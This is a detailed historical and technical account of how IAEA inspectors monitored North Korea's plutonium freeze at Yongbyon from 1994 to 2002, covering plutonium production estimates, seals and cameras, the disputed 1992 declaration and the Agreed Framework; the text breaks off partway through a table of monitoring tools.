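# Monitoring the nuclear freeze at Yongbyon, North Korea, 1994 to 2002

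## Making plutonium at Yongbyon, and how seals and cameras verify a shutdown

Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear research centre, about 100 kilometres north of the capital, Pyongyang. North Korea began producing plutonium there in the 1980s. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the two materials from which countries make nuclear weapons. On 21 October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to stop operating and building its plutonium plants, in exchange for two light-water reactors, fuel oil and better relations. The two governments called the deal the Agreed Framework, and the halt became known as the freeze. The freeze covered five facilities: a small working reactor, two unfinished reactors, a fuel fabrication plant and a reprocessing plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked that all five stayed shut from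 November 1994 until North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002.

### The route from ore to plutonium

Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts, so anyone who wants it has to make it in a reactor. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. When uranium-235 nuclei split, they give off heat and release the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of those neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want.

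Plutonium production at Yongbyon started in the fuel fabrication plant. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) traces the steps building by building, using IAEA data and a Stanford delegation's visits to the site. Uranium concentrate ("yellowcake") arrived by rail. Workers reduced it to uranium dioxide, purified that, and converted it with hydrofluoric acid into uranium tetrafluoride. They then heated the tetrafluoride with magnesium chips to about 600°C to produce uranium metal. After adding half a percent of aluminium, they formed the metal into rods and sealed each rod in a thin jacket, or cladding, of magnesium-aluminium alloy. The plant could make 100 tonnes of fuel a year, enough for two full loads of the working reactor. This was far more than that reactor needed, because North Korea had sized the plant to supply the two larger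 reactors as well.

The rods went into the 5 MWe reactor, which started up in 1986. The name refers to its rated electrical output of 5 megawatts, but plutonium production depends on its heat output, which is about 25 megawatts. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) described a core of 812 vertical channels, each holding up to ten rods stacked end to end. Each rod is about 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick and weighs about 6.2 kilograms, so a full core holds about 8,000 rods, or about 50 tonnes of uranium.

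Carbon dioxide gas cools this reactor, and graphite blocks slow its neutrons. Britain and France developed the type in the 1950s to make both weapons plutonium and electricity, and the designs are largely unclassified. It suited North Korea for several reasons. Graphite and the magnesium fuel cladding absorb very few neutrons, which leaves enough to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. A light-water reactor needs enriched fuel because ordinary water absorbs more neutrons, so a country must have an enrichment plant or a supplier. The operator of a gas-graphite reactor can also remove the fuel early, before too much plutonium-239 absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, which bomb designers try to avoid. Finally, the magnesium cladding corrodes in water, so the fuel cannot stay in a pond indefinitely. This gives even a civilian programme a reason to own a reprocessing plant.

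The operators normally shut the reactor down to change the whole core. In the spring of 1994, the unloading took about a month. The discharged rods, now called spent fuel, went into a pond next to the reactor, where water cools them and shields people from their radiation. They usually stay there for several months while the most intense radioactivity dies away. The wait is for safety, but a government in a hurry can skip most of it. Albright notes that in 1949 the United States processed fuel from its Hanford weapons reactors five days after discharge.

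The last step takes place at the reprocessing plant across the river, a building 180 metres long and six storeys high that North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers there dissolve the spent fuel and send the solution through a series of mixing and settling tanks, which separate the plutonium from the uranium and the highly radioactive fission products. They purify the plutonium and convert it to an oxide powder inside glove boxes. The fission products end up as liquid waste in tanks. Albright put the capacity of the plant's first processing line at 110 to 160 tonnes of fuel a year, enough to process a full core from the 5 MWe reactor in three and a half to five months. He inferred this from the size of the reactors the line would serve, and the real pace could have been slower.

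### How much plutonium the reactors could make

Outsiders can estimate a reactor's plutonium output from the heat it has produced, because heat and plutonium both come from the same neutrons. For a gas-graphite reactor making weapons-grade material, Albright used this relation:

plutonium in grams = heat output in megawatts × days at full power × 0.9

The 5 MWe reactor produces 25 megawatts of heat, so 270 full-power days a year gives 6,750 megawatt-days. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, that makes 6,075 grams, or about 6 kilograms a year. The 0.9 figure can be off by up to 10 percent, depending on how long the fuel stays in the reactor.

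The unfinished reactors were far larger: a 50 MWe reactor at Yongbyon and a 200 MWe reactor at Taechon, some 20 kilometres away. In *Getting Back to Go*, Jon Wolfsthal (2003), a non-proliferation analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that all three reactors together could supply plutonium for more than 50 weapons a year. His yearly figures for the two larger reactors are higher than Albright's.

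| Reactor | Heat output (MW) | Plutonium a year, Albright (kg) | Plutonium a year, Wolfsthal (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe | 25 | 5 to 6.6 | 6 |
| 50 MWe | 200 | 40 to 53 | 56 |
| 200 MWe | 600 to 800 | 140 to 180 | 220 |

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how steadily the reactors would run. Albright assumed that they would reach 60 to 80 percent of their full yearly output, and 60 percent is close to the historical average for commercial reactors of this type. The formula gives 56 or 220 kilograms only if the two big reactors run at full power for more than 300 days a year, with the Taechon reactor at the top of its estimated range. Wolfsthal's figures are therefore better read as upper limits. Albright also doubted that North Korea meant to use the Taechon reactor for weapons. If it were run for electricity, it would make perhaps 90 to 120 kilograms of lower-grade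 plutonium a year.

By any of these estimates, the two unfinished reactors account for more than 95 percent of the potential plutonium output. The ban on construction therefore prevented more plutonium production than the rest of the freeze, assuming North Korea would otherwise have finished the reactors and kept them running.

The same formula works for a batch of fuel. Albright's middle estimate was that each tonne of the core North Korea unloaded in 1994 had given off 600 megawatt-days of heat. For 48 tonnes, the formula gives roughly 26 kilograms of plutonium, or about 3 grams for each of the some 8,000 rods. Albright's published figure was 25 kilograms, plus or minus 8. The margin is wide because the estimate depends on how much heat the reactor had produced, and without reliable operating records nobody outside North Korea knew that exactly.

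### Accounts, seals and cameras

Nuclear inspection relies on bookkeeping, which the IAEA calls material accountancy. A plant's operator records how much nuclear material it holds and every transfer in or out, the government reports these figures, and the IAEA checks them with its own counts and measurements. For a given period, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in or what the reactor produced, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they find. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Checking fuel rods is mostly counting. In a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes in solution, every measurement has some error, so the difference is almost never zero. Inspectors must judge whether measurement error alone could explain it.

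A shut plant is much simpler to monitor. Nothing should come in, go out or change, so inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone has moved or used anything. They rely on containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, lids and seals that nobody can get past without leaving a trace. Surveillance means watching, in person or with cameras and other sensors.

According to the IAEA, a seal lets an inspector close a container or a hatch, come back three years later and know whether anyone has opened it. The agency's standard seal since the 1960s has been a copper and brass disc about the size of a coin. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how it works. The inspector loops a stranded wire around or through whatever must stay shut, threads it into the metal base and snaps on a cap, which traps the wire inside. On returning, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure for damage,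 cuts the wire and takes all the pieces back to Vienna.

The laboratory then has to establish that the returned seal is the original and not a copy. A number alone would be easy to forge. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment guide, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the inside of each cap has random scratches and smears of solder. Staff photograph these marks before the seal is issued and compare them with a second photograph when it comes back. They must also consider whether the container has been tampered with, because someone could cut a hole in the back of a box and weld it shut again without disturbing the seal on the front.

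The procedure can be slow to reveal tampering. A metal seal sends no signal, so a break goes unnoticed until an inspector next looks at it, and a skilled forgery might go undetected until the laboratory has examined the seal. Electronic seals, which pass light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time of every opening, reduce part of this delay. During the freeze, ordinary metal seals still had to go to Vienna to be verified. In 2022 the agency was also introducing a new seal without electronics that inspectors can verify on the spot.

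Cameras cover areas that a seal cannot close. The agency positions them to view the whole area of interest and sets the interval between pictures well below the shortest time in which anyone could remove an item. It wants at least two pictures of any movement, because two show the direction. If a crew needed 30 minutes to lift a cask of spent fuel out of a pond and drive it away, a camera taking a picture every ten minutes would record them at least twice. Cameras work best where little normally happens, such as a storage pond, because any activity stands out. In a busy plant, an inspector has to sort through thousands of pictures of legitimate work. The record is also easy to spoil, since pictures taken without light are useless, whether the power failed or someone turned off the lights.

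A broken seal or a dark stretch of film does not prove that anyone has taken material, since a seal's wire can snap by accident. The IAEA treats such an event as an anomaly and resolves it by measuring the material again. Where material is hard to reach, the agency prefers to use two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that would not both fail from the same cause.

Seals and cameras give inspectors a high chance of detecting tampering, but they can't prevent it. According to the IAEA's equipment guide, the agency's seals do not provide physical protection and were not meant to. Someone with wire cutters can cut a seal in a second and cover a camera lens about as quickly. Any restraint on the country comes from how it expects other governments to respond.

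### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors use seals and cameras largely to avoid repeating work. Suppose an inspector counts twenty fuel rods into a steel drum, weighs it and seals it. If the drum and seal are intact a year later, the inspector does not need to open the drum, because the earlier count and weight still hold. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Now suppose the wire is cut. All twenty rods may still be inside, but the inspector no longer knows that and has to open the drum and measure again. How much the inspector can learn from the second measurement depends on how detailed the first one was. If the first recorded only a count and a weight, twenty other rods of the same weight would pass.

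The agency also seals material that it has not yet measured, to keep it in place until inspectors can measure it. An intact seal then shows that the contents have not changed since they were sealed, but not what they are.

### How much material, and how fast

To avoid pursuing every missing gram, the IAEA uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. That is a planning figure that includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so a capable designer may need less. The figures in Wolfsthal's table work out to about 5 kilograms per weapon. At 6 kilograms a year, the 5 MWe reactor would need about 16 months to make one significant quantity. Using Albright's figure of 25 kilograms for the core unloaded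 in 1994, 8 kilograms corresponds to roughly 2,600 rods, or a third of the total, so a few missing rods would not matter much for a bomb.

The time available depends on the form the plutonium is in. The glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn each form into finished metal parts for a weapon: seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from oxide or other pure compounds, and one to three months from spent fuel. These estimates assume the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude the time for transport and for assembling the weapon.

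The agency derives its goals for timely detection from figures like these. Under inspection criteria it drew up around the time of the freeze, it aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, 8 kilograms of plutonium, within one month if the plutonium was already separated and within three months if it was still in spent fuel. Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium about three times as often as plutonium in spent fuel.

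The three-month goal looks rather long for Yongbyon. At Albright's estimated rates, the reprocessing plant could process a third of the 1994 core in five to seven weeks, so an inspector who came once a quarter might arrive after the plant had separated the plutonium from that fuel. This is a good argument for keeping inspectors on site continuously, as the IAEA did during the freeze.

### An idle plant and a complete declaration

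Inspectors can show that a known plant is idle much more easily than they can show that a country has declared all its nuclear material. For a known plant, they have a list of buildings and can check whether the seals are intact and whether anything has moved. To verify a country's full declaration, they must look for things that are not on any list and reconstruct events from before they arrived. This requires operating logs, measurements of old fuel, samples of dust and waste, and access to places the government may prefer to keep closed. Accounting records alone are not enough, because they can remain consistent even if the opening figure was false.

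The IAEA checks a declaration for correctness (whether the stated amounts are right) and completeness (whether anything is missing). For most of its history it had concentrated on material that governments had declared. It started a programme to improve its completeness checks only in 1993, after finding undeclared material and activities in some countries, and it first concluded that all the nuclear material in a country was in peaceful use only in 1999.

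*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a review by the US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, records that the IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five facilities. It also records that the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's initial declaration of May 1992, which reportedly listed about 90 grams of plutonium, and that the Agreed Framework had put that question off until much later. Seals applied in 1994 could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated before then, or whether it was working on something at a site the inspectors had never visited.

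## The disputed declaration and the deal to freeze, 1992 to 1994

In December 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force, but this took more than six years, until 10 April 1992. North Korea submitted its initial declaration on 4 May.

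The declaration surprised the IAEA. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name), the agency had officially known only about a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. The declaration added all five of the plants that North Korea would later freeze. Some inspectors had heard about other facilities before the declaration. In a talk recorded in *Presentations by David Albright* (2000), Albright described a 1991 visit during which North Korean officials came to the chief inspector's room late at night and told him about several more facilities.

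North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 percent of a significant quantity, in a single run at the reprocessing plant in the spring of 1990. The plutonium came from damaged rods that operators had removed from the 5 MWe reactor. Albright calculated that this would take only about 70 rods containing some 130 grams of plutonium, with the other 40 grams lost to waste and equipment. Officials insisted that virtually all the other fuel had been in the reactor since it started up in 1986.

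### What the samples showed

During their first inspections in 1992, IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers had purified the plutonium. North Korea allowed this, apparently without knowing how much the samples could reveal. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA veteran recalls that the agency had only just acquired the technique through its work in Iraq, and that North Korea "found out much later" what it could do.

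The first test dated the plutonium. Reactor fuel contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium that has built up so far, which resets the clock. New americium then accumulates at a known rate, so a laboratory can calculate the age from the ratio of the two kinds of atom:

years since purification = 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

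Plutonium has about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 one year after purification, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. Albright reports that the glove-box samples suggested separate reprocessing runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, every sample should have given the same date. Poor purification could leave some old americium behind and make plutonium look older than it was, but it could not make plutonium from 1990 appear to date from 1991.

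The second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Reprocessing does not change that share, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plutonium recovered from a batch of fuel should have the same isotope ratios as the traces left in the waste. At Yongbyon, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared the two to a pair of gloves that did not match. The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste that the inspectors had not seen.

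The isotope ratios also indicated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or had run at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which implied that each rod contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small 1975 experiment with fuel from the research reactor had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed for differences in irradiation between rods. Some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, though not for the glove-box results. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

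### How much plutonium was missing

The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. IAEA inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from the research reactor, the undeclared plutonium would amount to a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken extra rods from the 5 MWe reactor, it might have several kilograms.

The larger amount was possible because the 5 MWe reactor had shut down for a long period in 1989. US Defense Secretary Les Aspin said in December 1993 that the shutdown had lasted 100 days. Another US official later called this a rough figure and said the true length was closer to 70 days, which most later accounts use. The length of the shutdown limits how many rods the operators could have replaced. From experience with similar British reactors, Albright judged that 70 days might be enough for only half the core. But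 in 1994 North Korea unloaded nearly the whole core in less than a month with two machines, and nobody outside the country knew whether it had one or two in 1989. He therefore assumed that 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel could have been removed.

Albright then estimated how much plutonium each tonne of fuel contained. This depends on the fuel's burn-up, the heat it has produced per tonne. The isotope ratios in the samples corresponded to a burn-up of about 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, or about 0.28 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. Multiplying by 25 to 50 tonnes gave a range of 7 to 14 kilograms.

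The top of that range is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the sampled plutonium was typical of the whole core. Fuel in the centre of a reactor has several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge. A US official told Albright that the core's average burn-up in 1989 was only about 200 megawatt-days per tonne, which would reduce the total to about 10 kilograms.

Later estimates were lower still. The physicists Christensen, Huber and Jaffke calculated 8.8 kilograms for a complete core in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013). In 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework*, the non-proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis reports that a US intelligence committee cut its worst-case figure from 12 kilograms to between 8.3 and 8.5.

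| Estimate | Separated plutonium (kg) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | 0.09 | Only damaged rods reprocessed |
| Albright | 7 to 14 | Half or all of the core removed, at the burn-up of the samples |
| Albright, using a US official's average burn-up | about 10 | All of the core removed |
| Christensen and colleagues | 8.8 | All of the core removed, at lower burn-up |
| US intelligence committee, revised | 8.3 to 8.5 | Worst case |

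The US government's best-known assessment came before these reductions. According to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea*, a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1993 gave a "better than even chance" that North Korea already had a nuclear device or two, after separating between 12 and 13 kilograms of plutonium. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and US national laboratories later questioned whether there had been enough for even one bomb. The claim that North Korea had "one or two bombs" in 1994 therefore relied on the high end of the evidence. The operators had time to remove a core during the shutdown, but that did not prove they had removed one.

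### The two suspected waste sites

Reprocessing more fuel produces more radioactive waste, so finding hidden waste could have narrowed the estimate. In late 1992 the IAEA received US satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared.

One suspected waste site was outdoors, near the research reactor. Early images showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, which resembled waste stores at other Soviet-supplied reactors, including one in Iraq. Later images showed the structure covered with earth and plants. A declared waste site nearby was new and had barely been used.

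The other was a building about 50 metres long, some 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant. Early images showed two storeys but later ones showed only one, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Other images showed two trenches between the building and the reprocessing plant, possibly for waste pipes.

Inspectors had already visited this building in September 1992, under a North Korean offer to let the agency see any site it wished. According to Albright, their hosts first took them to a nearby coal plant and let them see the building only after a weekend's wait. The inspectors had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint. They saw a one-storey military store, with freshly moved earth outside and a floor consistent with a hidden basement, but found no sign of nuclear waste. Some of them doubted afterwards that it was a waste site. Olli Heinonen, who later headed the IAEA's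 safeguards department, told Christensen and colleagues that he did not believe North Korea had moved its liquid high-level waste there. A further inspection might therefore have found an empty basement and left the amount of plutonium unresolved.

When the IAEA asked to look beneath the floor and take samples, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and it objected to inspections based on foreign intelligence. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement lets the agency request when it wants access beyond its normal inspections. It was the IAEA's first attempt to use this power at an undeclared location. On 25 February its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, saw the satellite images and backed him. Albright says the Board gave North Korea one month to comply,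 but Fischer says three months.

On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council voted thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

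North Korea then claimed a "unique status", neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. It allowed inspectors to maintain seals and cameras at its declared plants but refused full inspections. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, Blix told the Board in December 1993 that this limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance that even the declared plants were being used peacefully.

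### The fuel discharge of May 1994

The other evidence was inside the 5 MWe reactor. If North Korea was telling the truth, nearly all of the roughly 8,000 fuel rods there had been in place since 1986, but if it had replaced the core in 1989, they were the second load.

The IAEA wanted to set aside about 300 rods from chosen positions and measure them later. Their gamma radiation, mainly from the fission product caesium-137, would show each rod's burn-up, and the measurements together would give a three-dimensional map of the core. According to Christensen and colleagues, if the operators had replaced only the damaged rods in 1989, as North Korea's account implied, the map would have shown sudden drops in burn-up at those few positions. If they had replaced half the core, the drops would have appeared in many places. If they had replaced all of it, burn-up would have changed smoothly across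 the core.

The map would work only if inspectors knew where each rod had been. A rod with low burn-up might have spent eight years near the edge of the core, or five years nearer the centre. Even with known positions, the test relied partly on North Korea's claim that it had replaced some damaged rods. Experts whom Christensen and colleagues interviewed would not say how precisely the test could have measured the missing plutonium.

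In April 1994 North Korea announced that it would refuel the reactor. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading fuel, without the measures the agency had requested. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not select any rods. It had said that unloading would take two months, but by 27 May, with a second machine and crews reportedly working around the clock, it had removed almost half the fuel.

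North Korea argued that its method would preserve the evidence. In telexes reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994* (1994), its officials said that crews were putting 40 rods from four fuel channels into each basket. They said the crews were recording the basket, the channel and the order of the rods so that inspectors could reconstruct the core once the "unique status" ended. They argued that setting rods aside was part of the full inspections that this status ruled out. They also complained that when North Korea itself had proposed measuring the core in early 1993, the IAEA had dismissed the value of doing so.

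Blix replied that nobody could verify the operators' records or reconstruct the core from them. His was the stronger argument, because the measurements were meant to check North Korea's account and could not do so if they depended on North Korea's own records. No other record existed for rods unloaded before the inspectors began watching. According to Hansard (1994), Britain's parliamentary record, Blix also told the Security Council that no technical or safety reason had required the discharge to start in May, and that the operators could have paused it at any time.

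On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed. It called the situation "irreversible" because later access to the fuel would not show where each rod had been in the core. Inspectors could still count the rods and measure the plutonium in them.

The reactor's graphite also held a record of how much plutonium it had made. Unlike the fuel, the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, and neutrons change the isotope ratios of trace elements in it, such as boron and titanium. Analysts can estimate the reactor's total plutonium production by drilling samples from a few hundred points. The physicist Steve Fetter proposed the method in 1993, and tests at a British reactor later showed an accuracy of 1 to 5 percent. By the figures of Christensen and colleagues, the lifetime total would be about 28 kilograms if the reactor had used one core and about 36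 if it had used two. The method could easily distinguish these totals, but North Korea would have to let inspectors drill into its reactor.

### Could antineutrino detectors have settled it?

Christensen and colleagues investigated whether inspectors could have answered the question without touching the fuel. Fission products in a reactor emit antineutrinos, particles that no practical shield can stop. Inspectors can estimate the reactor's power from the number that a detector outside the building records. The antineutrinos' energies also differ slightly depending on whether uranium or plutonium is fissioning, which gives a separate estimate of burn-up. The researchers simulated how 5-tonne detectors would have performed at places the IAEA could reach.

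A detector installed beside the 5 MWe reactor in May 1992 would have been too late to show whether the reactor held a single core irradiated since 1986 or a second core run harder since 1989. By then, either core would have had the same power and burn-up.

A detector at the research reactor, 1.2 kilometres away, could have done better if the IAEA had installed it years earlier. It would have picked up the 5 MWe reactor's signal during the roughly 100 days a year when the research reactor was off. North Korea said the 5 MWe reactor had run at about 8 megawatts of heat after the 1989 shutdown. A fresh core would have needed about 18 megawatts to reach the burn-up declared in 1992. In simulation, the detector could distinguish these power levels at a little over three standard deviations, so a reading at the higher level would have been strong evidence for a second core.

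Another detector could have looked for reprocessing waste, which still emits antineutrinos after several years. It would have found a suggestive signal, at two standard deviations, in about 55 days if placed 25 metres from the waste of a whole core. The military boundary at the suspect building would have kept it 80 metres away, where it would have needed at least ten years.

These results show what was physically possible, but inspectors could not have used the method in 1994. At ground level, cosmic rays would have produced up to about 1,000 false events for every real one at the research reactor, and about 3,000 at the waste. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that no detector in the 1990s could reject enough of this background, and that none had been shown to do so by 2013. They also assume that North Korea would have allowed the detectors and not tried to defeat them.

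### The terms of the Agreed Framework

After the discharge, the crisis came close to war. On 10 June the IAEA Board suspended its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former US president Jimmy Carter then met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. He returned with a North Korean offer to leave the reactor unfuelled, not reprocess the discharged rods and let the inspectors stay.

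Albright recalled that by this point US attention had moved from what North Korea had done before 1992 to the fuel now in the pond, which held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. Negotiators would first stop that plutonium from being made into bombs and deal with the past later. The Agreed Framework, whose text appears in IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), put the two governments' obligations in that order.

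| Stage | North Korea's obligations | US obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze the five facilities and let the IAEA monitor them | |
| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade and investment | Do the same, and begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| On signing a reactor supply contract | Allow normal inspections to resume at facilities outside the freeze | Organise a consortium to finance and supply the reactors |
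| After a "significant portion" of the reactor project, before key nuclear components arrive | Comply fully with the safeguards agreement, including steps the IAEA needs to verify the initial declaration | |
| On completion of the reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the frozen facilities | Provide two light-water reactors, with about 2,000 megawatts of electrical capacity in total |

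North Korea also agreed to remain in the NPT and to store the spent fuel safely until the two countries could dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. The United States promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed to move towards normal relations.

Full verification therefore had to wait for construction. A supply agreement in December 1995 defined the "significant portion" as completion of the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings. According to the GAO, US officials expected the IAEA to start verifying the declaration in about 1999, while Fischer wrote that access was at least five to seven years away. The text set no date, so any delay to the reactors would also delay verification.

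The text also did not mention special inspections or the two suspected waste sites. US officials maintained that the phrase "all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA" covered both. In a briefing archived by The American Presidency Project, an official said that the IAEA would get the access it needed to resolve the question of past plutonium.

### Two readings of the IAEA's mandate

The IAEA had not signed the Agreed Framework, so it needed its own authority to monitor the freeze. On 4 November 1994 the president of the Security Council read a statement asking the agency to take all steps it considered necessary for the monitoring. The IAEA Board authorised the work on 11 November, and inspectors reached the plants on 23 November.

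The NPT allows a country to run reactors and separate plutonium under inspection, so a complete shutdown went beyond North Korea's treaty obligations. The Council's statement addressed this legal difficulty by calling the freeze a "voluntary measure" but saying that monitoring it fell within the verification activities of the safeguards agreement (UN Security Council, *3451st meeting*, 1994). Extracts published by the IAEA show that the Council also described the safeguards agreement as binding and in force.

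The IAEA treated monitoring the freeze as a subset of its work under the safeguards agreement, which would remain in force as long as North Korea was a party to the NPT. North Korea said the agreement did not currently apply to the frozen plants. It accepted monitoring there only because of its deal with Washington.

Both the IAEA and North Korea could cite the Agreed Framework. It said that North Korea would "allow implementation" of the safeguards agreement, which supported the IAEA. But it restored normal inspections only at facilities outside the freeze and left full compliance until later, which supported North Korea. The IAEA had the better legal case, since North Korea had suspended its withdrawal from the NPT and then promised to remain a party. But the IAEA could not force North Korea to admit its inspectors, and the Security Council had been unwilling to do so in 1993.

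The disagreement affected the inspectors' daily work. If the IAEA was right, inspectors could request samples and measurements related to past plutonium production as part of their normal duties. Under North Korea's interpretation, they could check only that the plants were idle, and their right to be there would end if the deal collapsed.

### The argument over postponing verification

American critics attacked the delay as soon as the two governments signed. According to the GAO, they argued that the delay rewarded North Korea for breaking its obligations and let the country renegotiate a treaty that other members had to follow. They also warned that North Korea could exploit the lack of firm dates. Fischer adds the complaint that Washington was paying North Korea to stop something it should never have started. The IAEA was also unhappy, because its first attempt to inspect an undeclared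 site against a government's wishes had failed and it would have to wait at least five years to try again.

US officials replied that North Korea would not concede this point and that they had negotiated the best deal available. They said the deal was in some respects stricter than the NPT, because it banned reprocessing and required North Korea to dismantle its plants. They also argued that the order of the steps protected the United States. If North Korea backed out early, it would have gained only some fuel oil and help with storing its spent fuel. If it later refused to allow inspections of its past nuclear activities, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors, without the nuclear components needed to run them.

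Accepting the delay made sense if the alternative was no freeze, because the freeze covered much more plutonium than North Korea was suspected of hiding. The undeclared plutonium probably came to less than 10 kilograms, and perhaps far less. The spent fuel in the pond contained about 25 kilograms, and the unfinished 50 MWe reactor could eventually have made at least 40 more each year. Fischer notes that the critics offered no credible alternative, and most eventually accepted the deal with reluctance.

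The objection to the missing dates was stronger. US officials had counted the oil and unfinished buildings that Washington would lose if the deal failed, but the IAEA could also lose evidence while it waited. The Agreed Framework did not explicitly require anyone to preserve that evidence, some of which was radioactive and would decay before inspectors were allowed to measure it.

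## How inspectors monitored the frozen plants, and what they established

IAEA inspectors were already at Yongbyon when the freeze began. They had been there continuously since May 1994, when crews were unloading the 5 MWe reactor. In early September North Korea had also let them into the fuel fabrication plant and the fresh fuel stores. From 23 to 28 November an IAEA technical team toured all five facilities. It confirmed that the three working plants had shut down and that construction of the two larger reactors had stopped, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1995), which the agency updated each year under the same title.

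### What the freeze ruled out

On 11 November 1994, Hans Blix gave the IAEA Board a working definition of the freeze. North Korea would not operate the five facilities or do any construction work on them or on new facilities related to them. It would store the spent fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. If operators needed to move nuclear material or equipment inside the plants, carry out maintenance, or send nuclear material elsewhere, they would do so only while inspectors watched or under some other arrangement with the agency.

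US officials told the GAO that North Korea and the IAEA had reached an understanding on this definition. It also covered equipment that North Korea had already made for the unfinished reactors, such as graphite blocks.

The rule about observation made the inspectors' work much easier because any change that the operators had not announced was a breach, whatever the reason. Without the rule, an inspector who found a pump missing would have had to work out whether the operators had taken it away for repair or for use in another plant.

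The same rule allowed North Korea to keep the plants in working order. Operators did maintenance at the 5 MWe reactor in the spring of 1995 with inspectors present. In May 1998 North Korea asked the IAEA to detach some of its seals at the reprocessing plant so that operators could inspect and maintain the equipment. According to the IAEA's 1998 report, the agency replied that inspectors would have to watch all the work, and that nobody should decontaminate the equipment or put solutions into the process lines, because either could disturb the traces of earlier reprocessing. The work started on 27 May.

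That spring, North Korea also asked to build an oil-fired boiler at the site of the 5 MWe reactor, using turbines and generators already there, to produce electricity and heat for the district. The ban on construction "of any kind" at a frozen facility, if read strictly, would have ruled this out. The IAEA did not object, on the understanding that inspectors could visit the boiler building and related support buildings to confirm that their new use was unrelated to the frozen programme. North Korea confirmed this understanding on 22 May.

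The freeze applied to specific buildings that the two sides had identified at each site, and inspectors had trouble getting into some of the other buildings. In *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022), the IAEA reported that workers at the fuel fabrication plant continued to purify uranium concentrate throughout the freeze. This early step in making fuel was not subject to safeguards. The workers did not convert the purified material to uranium dioxide, which is the next step. Without that step and the later ones, the plant could not make new fuel rods.

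### Seals, cameras, sensors and photographs

Inspectors used different tools at different plants, depending on what could move there and what North Korea would accept.

| Facility | Condition during the freeze | Main monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor, Yongbyon | Shut, with its fuel unloaded | Seals and cameras at the reactor and the spent fuel pond |
| Fuel fabrication plant, Yongbyon | Shut, except for uranium purification | Seals on equipment and uranium scrap |
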